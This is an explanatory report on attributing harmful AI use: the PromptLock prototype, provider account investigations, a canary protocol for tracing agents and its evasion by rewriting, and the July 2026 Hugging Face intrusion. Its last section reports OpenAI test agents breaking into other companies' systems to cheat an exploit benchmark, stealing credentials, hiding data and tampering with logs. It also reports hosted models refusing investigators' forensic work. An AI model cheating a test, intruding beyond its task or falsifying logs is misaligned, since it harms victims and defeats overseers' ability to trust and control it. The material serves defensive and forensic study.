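# Tracing harmful uses of AI when inference is anonymous and distributed

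## What it means to trace a harmful use of AI

Tracing a harmful use of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out afterwards who was responsible for it. This is a form of attribution, which means identifying the machine, account, person or organisation behind an act. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, treats the attribution of cyber operations as a process with intertwined technical, legal and political sides. Police and security firms have traced ordinary computer crime for decades. AI changes the traces they can expect to find, and which ones they find depends mostly on how the offender ran the model.

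Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. Most people use a hosted model such as ChatGPT, which they reach through an account and which runs on the servers of a company (the provider). With an open-weight model, anyone can freely download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report* that people can use and modify such models without oversight or control by the original developer. Someone who runs one on a home computer need not send the developer anything.

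### From the harm to the person behind it

An investigation usually begins with the harm, such as an encrypted disk, a drained bank account or a fake picture. Investigators then try to identify, in turn, the tool that did the damage, the machine that ran or sent it, the account used, the person using that account and sometimes a sponsor that person was working for. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), Herbert Lin focuses on the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and warns that identifying one does not necessarily identify the next.

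Lin's invented example shows the gaps. George, who is in Greece, breaks into a computer in Arkansas and uses it to take control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The Arkansas computer belongs to Karen, who is 84 and has nothing to do with the attack. Investigators find Karen's network address in the San Francisco logs, and by subpoenaing her internet company they may get a name and street address. They may also get nothing, because the company has already discarded its record of which customer had the address that day, or because it puts many customers behind one shared address. If the investigators do get to Karen's computer, they may find malware on it that contacts an address in Greece. Then they have to start again under another country's law.

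Even if investigators reach the machine in Greece, anyone could have been using it, and anyone could have stolen George's password. Lin compares this to a road accident. If John Doe's car killed a pedestrian, it does not follow that Doe was driving. The clue that points to George is instead a question he posted in a private forum, eight days before the attack, about security at that same computer facility. Even a trace as personal as typing rhythm identifies someone only if investigators have a sample from a known person to compare it with. Without one, they can learn only that the same unknown person carried out two attacks.

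The last step, deciding who is responsible, is the least technical. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service. One could make a plausible case against China, Russia, Greece or the gang. Lin thinks no amount of forensic evidence will settle the question, because states have not agreed on when a state is responsible for a hacker's actions.

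When an AI model works as an agent, running commands and calling other software, investigators also have to connect what it did with what somebody told it to do. In *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) judge that investigators can collect the relevant records with established techniques but still lack a method for using them to make this connection. They expect the problem to grow as systems become more autonomous.

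### PromptLock: a tool without a maker

A 2025 case shows that investigators can learn a lot about a harmful AI tool without identifying its maker. On 25 August the security company ESET found an unusual piece of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment, on VirusTotal, an online repository for malware analysis. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, the program contained fixed prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the model wrote the malicious scripts while the program ran. ESET named it PromptLock. Its analysts knew the programming language, the model and the wording of the prompts, and they had versions for Windows and Linux. They knew only one thing about its origin, that the upload had come from somewhere in the United States. The sample Bitcoin address for the ransom didn't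 help, because it appears to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's anonymous creator.

Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, and his colleagues then came forward as the program's makers. They had built it as the prototype for their paper *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). Raz told CyberScoop, in *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*, that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned where the program came from two days after announcing it. On 3 September, ESET (2025) added to its research post that the academics had been in touch and that their prototype closely resembled the samples.

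In a press release of 27 August, ESET (2025) already considered PromptLock a proof of concept, and the company had seen no sign of it in attacks. ESET was right about the kind of thing it had found, but had no way to identify its creators from the file. Later accounts exaggerated ESET's mistake. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that ESET judged the files to be working ransomware from malicious actors, and the university also wrote that analysts had mistaken the prototype for real malware.

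Two features of PromptLock make it harder to trace. First, it used a model that its operator could run without an OpenAI account. A program that calls a hosted model normally carries a key or other credential for the service, and Staeves and colleagues list such credentials among the traces that can link a system to whoever is responsible for it. Second, investigators often link an attack to an earlier one by matching code, but PromptLock's model writes completely different code each time, as Raz told CyberScoop. An analyst could still match two copies of PromptLock, because the prompts inside it are fixed, but matching the scripts found on two victims' machines would be much harder.

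### What an ordinary hosted request leaves behind

Investigators have far more information to work with when the model is hosted. If someone signs in to ChatGPT from home and asks for help with a fraud, OpenAI collects the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). It also receives the network address, browser type, device details and time of each request, along with the prompts and uploaded files. A conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it within 30 days, unless it has a legal, security or anti-fraud reason to keep it, as it may after banning the account. The policy doesn't cover content that business customers send through OpenAI's programming interface, which is governed by separate agreements.

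Other parties hold the rest of the evidence. The internet provider may know which subscriber had the network address then, and the payment company knows whose card was charged. Whoever received the fraudulent message has a copy of the output, and the investigation often starts there. The user's own phone or computer may hold chat history, cached files, settings and the operating system's traces of the program in use. Staeves and colleagues add that usage and billing logs may be the only evidence left when investigators cannot access the model.

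A provider's records are most useful to someone who already knows which account to ask about. Except in emergencies, OpenAI's policy on government requests requires enough information to identify the account unambiguously (OpenAI, 2025). An investigator who has only the harmful text may not have that information.

Three technical arrangements remove some of these records. Onion routing sends traffic in layered encryption through several relays, machines that forward traffic for others, so that no single relay can identify both sender and destination. Tor is the best-known onion routing network. Distribution spreads the work of answering a request over many independently run machines, called nodes. In split inference, each node holds only some of the model's layers. Open weights let the user run the whole model alone. The table covers each arrangement separately, and its entries for open weights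 apply when the user owns the machine.

| Record | Who holds it | Onion routing | Distribution over nodes | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Provider; internet company can match it to a subscriber | Removes it: provider sees the last relay | Moves it to the nodes the user contacts | Removes it |
| Account | Provider | Leaves it | Removes it, unless the network registers users | Removes it |
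| Payment | Provider and payment company | Leaves it | Removes it, unless the network charges | Removes it |
| Prompt log | Provider | Leaves it | Scatters it, or no one writes it | Removes the provider's copy |
| Output | Provider, user, recipient | Leaves it | Removes the provider's copy | Removes the provider's copy |
| Traces on the user's device | User | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them, and adds the model file |

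Onion routing affects one of the six rows. If a person reaches a hosted model through Tor but signs in to an account in their own name, the provider still has the name. Open weights remove almost everything a provider would hold, though a user who rents a server to run the model leaves the hosting company with a contract, a payment record and perhaps usage logs. The column for distributed networks is the least certain, because it depends on how each network handles registration, charging and logging. In all three cases, the recipient still has a copy of the output, and traces remain on the user's device until somebody deletes them.

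### How much proof, and for what purpose

How sure investigators need to be depends on how the answer will be used. Three standards are common in this field: those for an intelligence judgement, a civil claim and a criminal conviction.

Intelligence agencies state how confident they are in their judgements. In the US guidelines that Lin quotes, high confidence generally means that analysts have high-quality information or that the question allows a solid judgement, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated. US analysts express likelihood separately, in terms that run from "remote" to "nearly certain", and Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* explains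 that they must not combine the two scales in one sentence.

In a US civil claim, such as a victim's suit for damages, the judge or jury decides whether the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the accused can have improperly gathered evidence excluded. That exclusion does not apply to officials deciding how to respond to a foreign intrusion. Lin describes their test as reasonableness given everything they know, and adds that they often have to act on low or moderate confidence.

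One piece of evidence can therefore be enough for one purpose and far too little for another. Karen's network address in the San Francisco logs might well support a warrant to search Karen's computer, for which US police need only probable cause, but it would be far too little for a conviction. Investigators can also be confident about the sponsor and unsure about the people. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant attributed a long espionage campaign to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. It had matched intrusion traffic to Shanghai internet providers, found that most of the remote sessions it examined used a Chinese keyboard setting, and compared the choice of victims with China's industrial priorities. Mandiant stated high confidence in the link to the unit but was far less certain of the real names behind the online personas it had found. That may be enough for a diplomatic protest, but a criminal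 court would have needed the names because it tries particular people.

### What the investigator can reach

Confidence also depends on access. An investigator can copy a seized hard disk and re-examine it, but may not be able to do the same with an AI system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can obtain. White-box access, which the developer normally has, covers the model's internals, including its weights, its training data and the process that produced it. Grey-box access, which a company using another firm's model typically has, covers the deployed system, including logs, prompts and records of the tools the model called, but not the model's internals. With black-box access, the investigator sees only inputs, outputs and behaviour, and needs the provider's cooperation for anything more.

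The paper illustrates the difference with an invented incident. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer, who has white-box access, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and stored documents, and can show that the suspected document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a finding of medium confidence. An outside regulator has only the outputs. It can build a stand-in model to show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but it cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in its inputs. It also discovers that the provider has since updated the model, and its conclusion has low confidence.

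Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask why a system misbehaved rather than who misused it, and they describe their scheme as a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated across real investigations. Its access levels still apply to tracing misuse. Police who hold only a victim's copy of a phishing email have black-box access, and they gain grey-box access when a provider hands over its logs.

Tracing also depends on how quickly each kind of evidence disappears. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the working memory of the AI chips as disappearing first, because later processing may overwrite it within a single request. Next is the context window, the full text the model had available when it answered, which is usually lost with the request unless someone logs it. Server logs, where they exist, last longer, and weights and training data are the most stable. However, they note that the durable evidence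 usually stays with the developer, out of reach of whoever first suffers the harm.

When a model's weights are open, anyone, including the police, can download and study them, but the weights reveal little about who misused the model. Thousands of other people may have the same file, and it doesn't record who typed what. An investigator would learn far more from the prompt, the context and any logs, but if these exist at all, they are on the machine the investigator is still trying to find.

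## How misuse of a hosted model is traced to an account

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can often see misuse while it is still going on. When something draws attention to an account, investigators read its logs, look for other accounts run by the same people, and compare their findings with information from elsewhere. Police need legal process to get the records. Most of what the public knows about providers' investigations comes from the providers' own reports, which give conclusions and some evidence but not the logs.

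### Detection and log search

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gets leads on misuse from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy.

Sometimes an outsider notices the misuse first. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic removed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

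Automated tools struggle to detect misuse when each request looks harmless on its own. A buyer for Russian defence customers asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, all of them routine office work. Weapons engineers in Yemen split their work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. In such cases, investigators have to read an account's requests together, which they can do only if the provider has kept them.

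How far back investigators can read a user's conversations depends on the provider, the product and the contract. OpenAI has a 30-day limit on keeping deleted ChatGPT conversations, so a victim who complains two months after the user deleted one may be too late. Anthropic can look back at least a month in some cases, and recently searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

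Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store the text of requests after answering them. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, and the provider still knows which customer holds the contract, but nobody can read the conversation later. In May 2026 Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. The platform sent their traffic through US infrastructure and used a zero-retention service to hide its content. But its developers also used Claude for their own work through other accounts, where they described the researchers as their customers. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator returned within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

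### Grouping accounts

People who expect a ban often run several accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Investigators therefore look for features the accounts share, such as servers, working methods, templates and registration patterns.

A French case shows how strong such a link can be. About 70 websites posed as independent local newsrooms and published articles that Claude had written or rewritten. On 11 September 2025, several of them published almost identical stories about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found that someone had registered the domains from France within a ten-week period and hosted all the sites behind a single deployment, whose identifier tied them to one Claude account. It traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm who had paid for the articles.

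A provider can be more confident that one actor runs a set of accounts than about who that actor is. Anthropic banned two groups of accounts that had produced briefings on Chinese dissidents for officials. The groups shared infrastructure, and Anthropic had high confidence that one actor ran both. It had only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with government clients rather than a state body.

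Shared infrastructure can also mislead investigators. In another Chinese surveillance investigation, two of three operations had used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that passes on its customers' traffic under its own address. Since a VPN's customers may have nothing else in common, this overlap justifies further investigation but is weak evidence of a link. Resellers cause a similar problem. Anthropic found one account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Banning such an account temporarily cuts off its customers without identifying them.

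### Matching with outside intelligence

The logs often contain more about the user than the registration details do. Anthropic removed three accounts that were planning influence campaigns for Iranian state propaganda bodies. Claude is not available in Iran, so the users registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs. But they repeatedly named their towns, institutions and jobs in their conversations, and the documents they produced carried official footers. Anthropic checked these details against public sources and named the institution behind each account. It gave no confidence level for these links, but the evidence is good because the conversations, documents and public record agreed.

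A user's self-description is much weaker evidence when nothing else supports it. An actor who used Claude to draft a proposal for an anti-torpedo system posed as a manufacturer in the US defence industry. Anthropic concluded that the actor was in China and associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, but it could not attribute the work to a particular organisation. It still banned the account, since a company can close an account for breaking its rules without knowing who owns it.

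Google's investigators can start with an actor they have already identified, at least as a cluster of activity, and then review its prompts. In an early report on misuse of Gemini, Google (2025) described doing this with government-backed hackers and influence operators whom its Threat Intelligence Group was already tracking. Starting with a known actor can make the attribution firmer, because the attribution rests on evidence from outside the model, but it is of little use against actors nobody has tracked before. Anthropic often starts with a suspicious account, so it can find new actors but then has to work out who they are.

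Google also has evidence that most model providers lack, because its security subsidiary, Mandiant, investigates break-ins for the victims. Google can therefore compare what a hacker asked Gemini with what the hacker did on a victim's network. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Gemini, Mandiant's work and its analysts' own research. The September 2026 edition covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. Google doesn't hold the account logs for those tools, so that part has to rest on other evidence.

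The logs can also help investigators outside the AI company. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes an Iranian group whose members posed as students and asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained encryption keys and the addresses of their command servers, the machines they used to direct their intrusions. Those details made it possible to disrupt the campaign more widely.

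### Legal process and the first ChatGPT warrant

OpenAI requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it discloses user data to US authorities, except in emergencies. In its figures on government requests, it separates account information, such as a name, email address and payment details, which an agency can seek with a subpoena, from the text and files that a user entered or received, which call for something like a search warrant.

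Police who already have a suspect can ask for that person's account. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre at Stanford Law School, gives the example of an FBI warrant to xAI for a known suspect's prompts to its Grok model. The first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data instead started with prompts and sought the person who wrote them. Brewster (2025) reported on it for Forbes in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, after a court in Maine unsealed it.

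Homeland Security agents had been looking since 2019 for the suspected operator of at least 15 dark-web forums, some with child sexual abuse material, according to heise online's *Precedent*. While chatting with undercover agents, the administrator of one site mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the exchanges. One prompt was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, according to Cybersecurity News' *DHS Asks OpenAI To Share Information on ChatGPT Prompts Used By Users*. The prompts were harmless but unusual, and the agents could give them to OpenAI and ask whose they were. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls this a reverse search, from the prompts to an unknown user.

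It is less clear whether the records identified the suspect. The headline at heise online credits ChatGPT data with the identification, but Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn writes only that the government sought to unmask the user and has since arrested a suspect (*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, 2025). The arrest does not prove that the name came from OpenAI, because the agents had also been talking to the administrator undercover and could have learned it from those conversations. The case shows that US investigators can obtain a warrant with little more than the text of some prompts, but it is weaker evidence that such a warrant produces a name. Damien Diggs, a former US attorney, expects many more such warrants, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), which gives the case as *U.S. v.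 Hoehner*.

### When the account belongs to a victim

In the cases so far, the account has belonged to the person misusing the model or to someone working with them. When someone uses a stolen API key, the credential a program uses to access a hosted model, the logs instead identify the customer it was stolen from. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, so the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners.

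In the case Microsoft calls Storm-2139, a group stole API keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service and sold access to the models. *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces an account of the method. Buyers connected to a proxy server, which used the stolen keys to send their requests to Microsoft in a form that imitated legitimate ones. Microsoft's records showed a paying customer asking for an image and did not include the buyer's name or network address.

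When Microsoft sued ten defendants in a Virginia court in December 2024, it didn't know their names or where they lived. According to CyberScoop, the company identified them only by the websites and tools they used, and asked the court to let it seize the group's infrastructure. In 2025 Microsoft named four of them, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Candid.Technology's *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits* adds that Microsoft had identified two more people in the United States but did not name them publicly.

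In its complaint, Microsoft links the named defendants to the service through evidence from outside the customers' accounts. It connects one, known online as cg-dot, to a version of the proxy software in a public GitHub repository under the same alias. It alleges that another, known as Drago, had access to proxy domains, stolen credentials and a version of the software built for Azure. These are allegations in a civil suit, and they concern the people who ran the service and therefore needed code, websites and a reputation among buyers. Buyers are harder to identify this way because their requests arrived through the same proxy under the same stolen keys.

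*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the theft of access to paid AI services is among the trends in Google's September findings.

### Canaries: planting something to search for

In the dark-web case, investigators had something to search for only because the suspect happened to quote a few prompts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes creating such a search term deliberately when the offender is using an AI agent. The paper starts from the problem that the victim sees what the agent does but not which account is behind it, while the provider sees the account but not what the agent does in the outside world. The evidence was split this way in the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, until its investigation and OpenAI's came together.

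Their protocol has an authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plant a recognisable signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. It has four steps:

1. The authority works out what the agent reads and puts canaries there. If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. If not, the authority has to guess where the agent will go next and place them in advance.
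2. It notes when the agent read the material, and sends each participating provider the list of canaries and a short time window around that moment.
3. The provider searches the sessions that were active in the window and scores each one by how many of the canaries appear in the text sent to the model.
4. It ranks the sessions that score high enough and finds the accounts behind them. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or return the results to the authority for investigation or legal process.

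The search takes place inside the provider, so the authority doesn't see other customers' conversations.

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as an invented reference code in a customer-service message. In the tests, the search recovered every code planted in a conversation or in a server's response. Codes planted in web pages did not always reach the model, because many agents shorten or clean up a page first. Even when another language model had extracted the page's content, the best-placed visible codes got through more than 60 per cent of the time.

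An operator who suspects a trap can have incoming text rewritten, which removes any exact string planted in it. For that situation Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content, such as the mood of a caller, the topic, or the layout of a page. None of these is rare, so the authority secretly picks *k* properties at random from a larger set of *n*, and the provider counts a session as a match if a classifier detects at least *m* of them. In the conversation tests *n* was 30. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, an operator who knew the five chosen properties could escape a match by removing three of them. An operator who doesn't know them can be certain of escaping only by removing 28 of the 30, and the properties are meant to be ones the agent needs for its task.

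The table gives results for *k* = 5. For the targeted rewriting in the fourth column, the operator knows all *n* properties but not which five the authority chose.

| Setting | Needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
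| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rephrasing does little damage except in conversations. Targeted rewriting nearly defeats the method there, because a short chat carries each property in only one or two places, whereas a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. Planting more properties helps. With nine in a conversation, targeted rewriting reduced recovery only from 100 to 84.7 per cent, while the messages more than doubled in length and lost over a quarter of their names and numbers. An operator could also discard every input it suspects of containing a canary, but at strict settings this removed 84 per cent of ordinary conversations and 46 per cent of ordinary web pages.

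The last column matters most for attribution. If 10,000 conversations are active in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent leaves the provider with about 150 innocent sessions to review as well as the one it is looking for. Requiring six matches out of nine reduces that to about 20 but finds only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues present the result as a ranked list for people to review, and on these figures a match on semantic canaries is a lead rather than proof. Matching an exact string produces far fewer false matches, but it works only against someone who isn't trying to hide.

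The tests also leave some doubt about how well the method would work in practice. The conversations were synthetic, the hacking agent ran a small model on 15 purpose-built exercises, and the false-match rate for those exercises comes from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Nobody has published a trial on a large provider's live logs.

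The protocol depends on three assumptions. The authority must be able to put content in front of the agent and know roughly when the agent read it. The provider must process the authority's request honestly and keep it secret from the customer. Most importantly, the provider must host the model and keep a log, at least for a while, that links each model request to an account. Chocron and colleagues therefore exclude agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. The search would also fail under a zero-retention contract unless the provider made an exception. If the agent runs on a stolen key, even a perfect match leads only to the key's owner.

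## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: how an unknown AI operator was identified

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face recovered thousands of the agents' commands but could not tell who was running the agents. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed this, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had been taking an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym and had broken in to find the answers. Both companies have since described their investigations, so outsiders can follow how they identified the operator.

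### Eleven days in July

The actions that Hugging Face recovered run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces. At first the agents worked only from an outside program they had taken over on Modal, a cloud service. They were inside Hugging Face's own systems from 11 to 13 July.

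Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a tool for security research. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. On 20 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the company still did not know which model it was.

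Hugging Face therefore did not know whether any provider had logs of the attack, or which provider to ask. The agents turned out to be running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which OpenAI was testing on its own systems with some safeguards switched off, so neither description was correct.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. By either date, OpenAI had read a description of an AI agent attacking another company, but it does not appear to have suspected its own agent.

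OpenAI had already seen warning signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which OpenAI's staff traced to an ExploitGym run and allowed to continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, an internal server that stores software packages. They rebuilt the server and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the relevant agents got out onto the internet.

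The alert that led to the identification came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. It concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test that afternoon. They found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, while cleaning up, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly the next day. If the agents had caused no further trouble inside OpenAI after 13 July, it might have taken much longer to discover what they had done elsewhere.

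### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

By then Hugging Face had done most of its own investigation. While shutting the attack down, it had recovered logs that the agents left on the outside machine they were using. Its investigators matched these with the company's platform logs and could then connect many of the agents' commands with their effects on Hugging Face's systems. They recovered about 17,600 actions, which they grouped into some 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of the actions, or 44 per cent, to 11 July.

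Much of this material was unreadable at first because the agents had split their data into pieces and encrypted it. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. The investigators found the rest after reproducing the encryption key.

The investigators used language models for the analysis because reading so many actions by hand was impractical, the company explains in a passage in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They began with hosted models, but the work involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much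 of the work.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. It estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials from going to another company. The model was useful to the investigators because no provider controlled how they used it, which is also why users of open-weight models are hard to trace.

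From the reconstruction, Hugging Face learned what the intruder had done and which credentials it had taken, but not who it was. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed to hold material from ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had been trying to cheat on ExploitGym. This narrowed the search to people running such a test, who could be a large company, a university group or a lone enthusiast.

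### Three links between two investigations

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff examined a file that agents had stored on the platform of a company OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single user account there, which the agents had been using to store data and tools between attacks. The staff preserved the account's files and, on 20 July, found Hugging Face credentials among them.

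OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the July break-in. The intruder had therefore taken two of the same credentials. OpenAI saw this as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face then supplied the other two links. In their own investigation, its investigators had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1. It is unclear when they first found the hostname, or whether they could have recognised it as OpenAI's.

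Even if they had recognised it, they could not have been sure what it meant. The agents had attacked OpenAI's Artifactory server as well as Hugging Face, and kept material from both in the Organization 1 account. An outside criminal attacking both companies could have left the same hostname, account and stolen credentials. Those three links showed that both companies were dealing with one intruder, but OpenAI might have been another victim. OpenAI's internal records then showed that the intruder was a set of its own test runs.

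The identification is about as secure as attribution gets. OpenAI admitted responsibility even though doing so was embarrassing, its records match Hugging Face's, and it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. Two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately reviewed the agents' behaviour.

In July, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* left open whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not used an open-weight model for its analysis. OpenAI's later account suggests that it would at least have found the Hugging Face credentials, since the alert and the search of the Organization 1 account did not depend on Hugging Face's work. But from the credentials alone, OpenAI could have learned only that its agents had obtained them somewhere, and it needed Hugging Face to report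 that an intruder had taken the same ones.

### What depended on the operator

Hugging Face had a decisive clue in the hostname but needed OpenAI's records to interpret it. It got them because OpenAI chose to come forward. OpenAI reported the credentials it had found, told Hugging Face of the likely connection the same day, and published it a day later. The canary protocol is meant for cases like this, where the victim and the provider each hold part of the evidence, but here direct contact between two willing companies was enough.

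Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, but what law enforcement did with the report is not public. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini. Its investigators might eventually have traced the agents to OpenAI through the hostname or the services the agents had used, but this would probably have taken longer than a day.

Even a cooperative operator can't assume that its logs are complete if it doesn't control the agents they record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with logs as part of their attempts to trick the test's scoring.

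### If the operator had been hostile

If a criminal had run the same intrusion with an open-weight model on a rented server, no provider would have held prompts or test records, and nobody would have called Hugging Face about stolen credentials. All three links would have been weaker, though not equally.

Evidence from the account at Organization 1 would have survived best, because Organization 1 holds its records whatever the operator does. But the account belonged to an uninvolved user whose credentials the agents had found in a public archive of leaked text, so the account holder's name would have led investigators to a victim, as with the stolen API keys in the Microsoft case. Organization 1's access logs, if it kept any, would have been more useful because they might have shown the network address from which the intruder connected. In this scenario, that address would have belonged to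 the rented server or a relay, and police would then have had to ask the next company for its records.

The stolen credentials would no longer have helped investigators find a suspect, but they could have helped confirm one. Hugging Face would still have known which credentials the intruder took, so if police had later seized a suspect's computer and found them on it, they would have had evidence tying that computer to the intrusion. The strength of that evidence would have depended on who else could have had the credentials. OpenAI's agents used 14 Hugging Face user credentials that were already in a public dataset, where anyone could have copied them. A credential that existed only inside Hugging Face's production systems would be much better evidence, unless the intruder had also posted it publicly.

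The hostname was the clue investigators could least have counted on. It turned up in Hugging Face's investigation because the agents were working from inside a company with its own named servers. A criminal's server might also have a name that leads to a hosting company and a customer, but the name might be generic, or the name in the logs might belong to an earlier victim's server. The last possibility is realistic, since the server with the revealing name in this case was also one the agents had broken into.

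Several outside services handled the agents' traffic or data, and investigators could have approached them without the operator's help. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents used four accounts on four services: one as a relay, one for storage, and two only to read data. They also used various public web tools that required no break-in. The table lists the services most relevant to the links. Most have not published their records, so the last column gives what each one held or might have held.

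| Third party | What the agents used it for | Evidence it could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Organization 1 | Storing credentials, tools and results in a leaked user account | The account, the stolen credentials in its files, possibly access logs |
| Modal and its customer | Running commands and relaying traffic | The agents' own logs, some of which Hugging Face recovered; possibly network addresses |
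| Link-shortening service | Carrying pieces of scripts | The scripts themselves, including references to OpenAI's server |
| Text-sharing and request-capture sites | Passing commands and results | Stolen data, possibly network addresses |

Much evidence can remain public, as it did on the link-shortening service. In September 2026, outside researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. They had found chains of shortened links in which each page held a fragment of code and the address of the next page. They decoded one chain into a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's Artifactory server. They then scanned millions of links and reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads.

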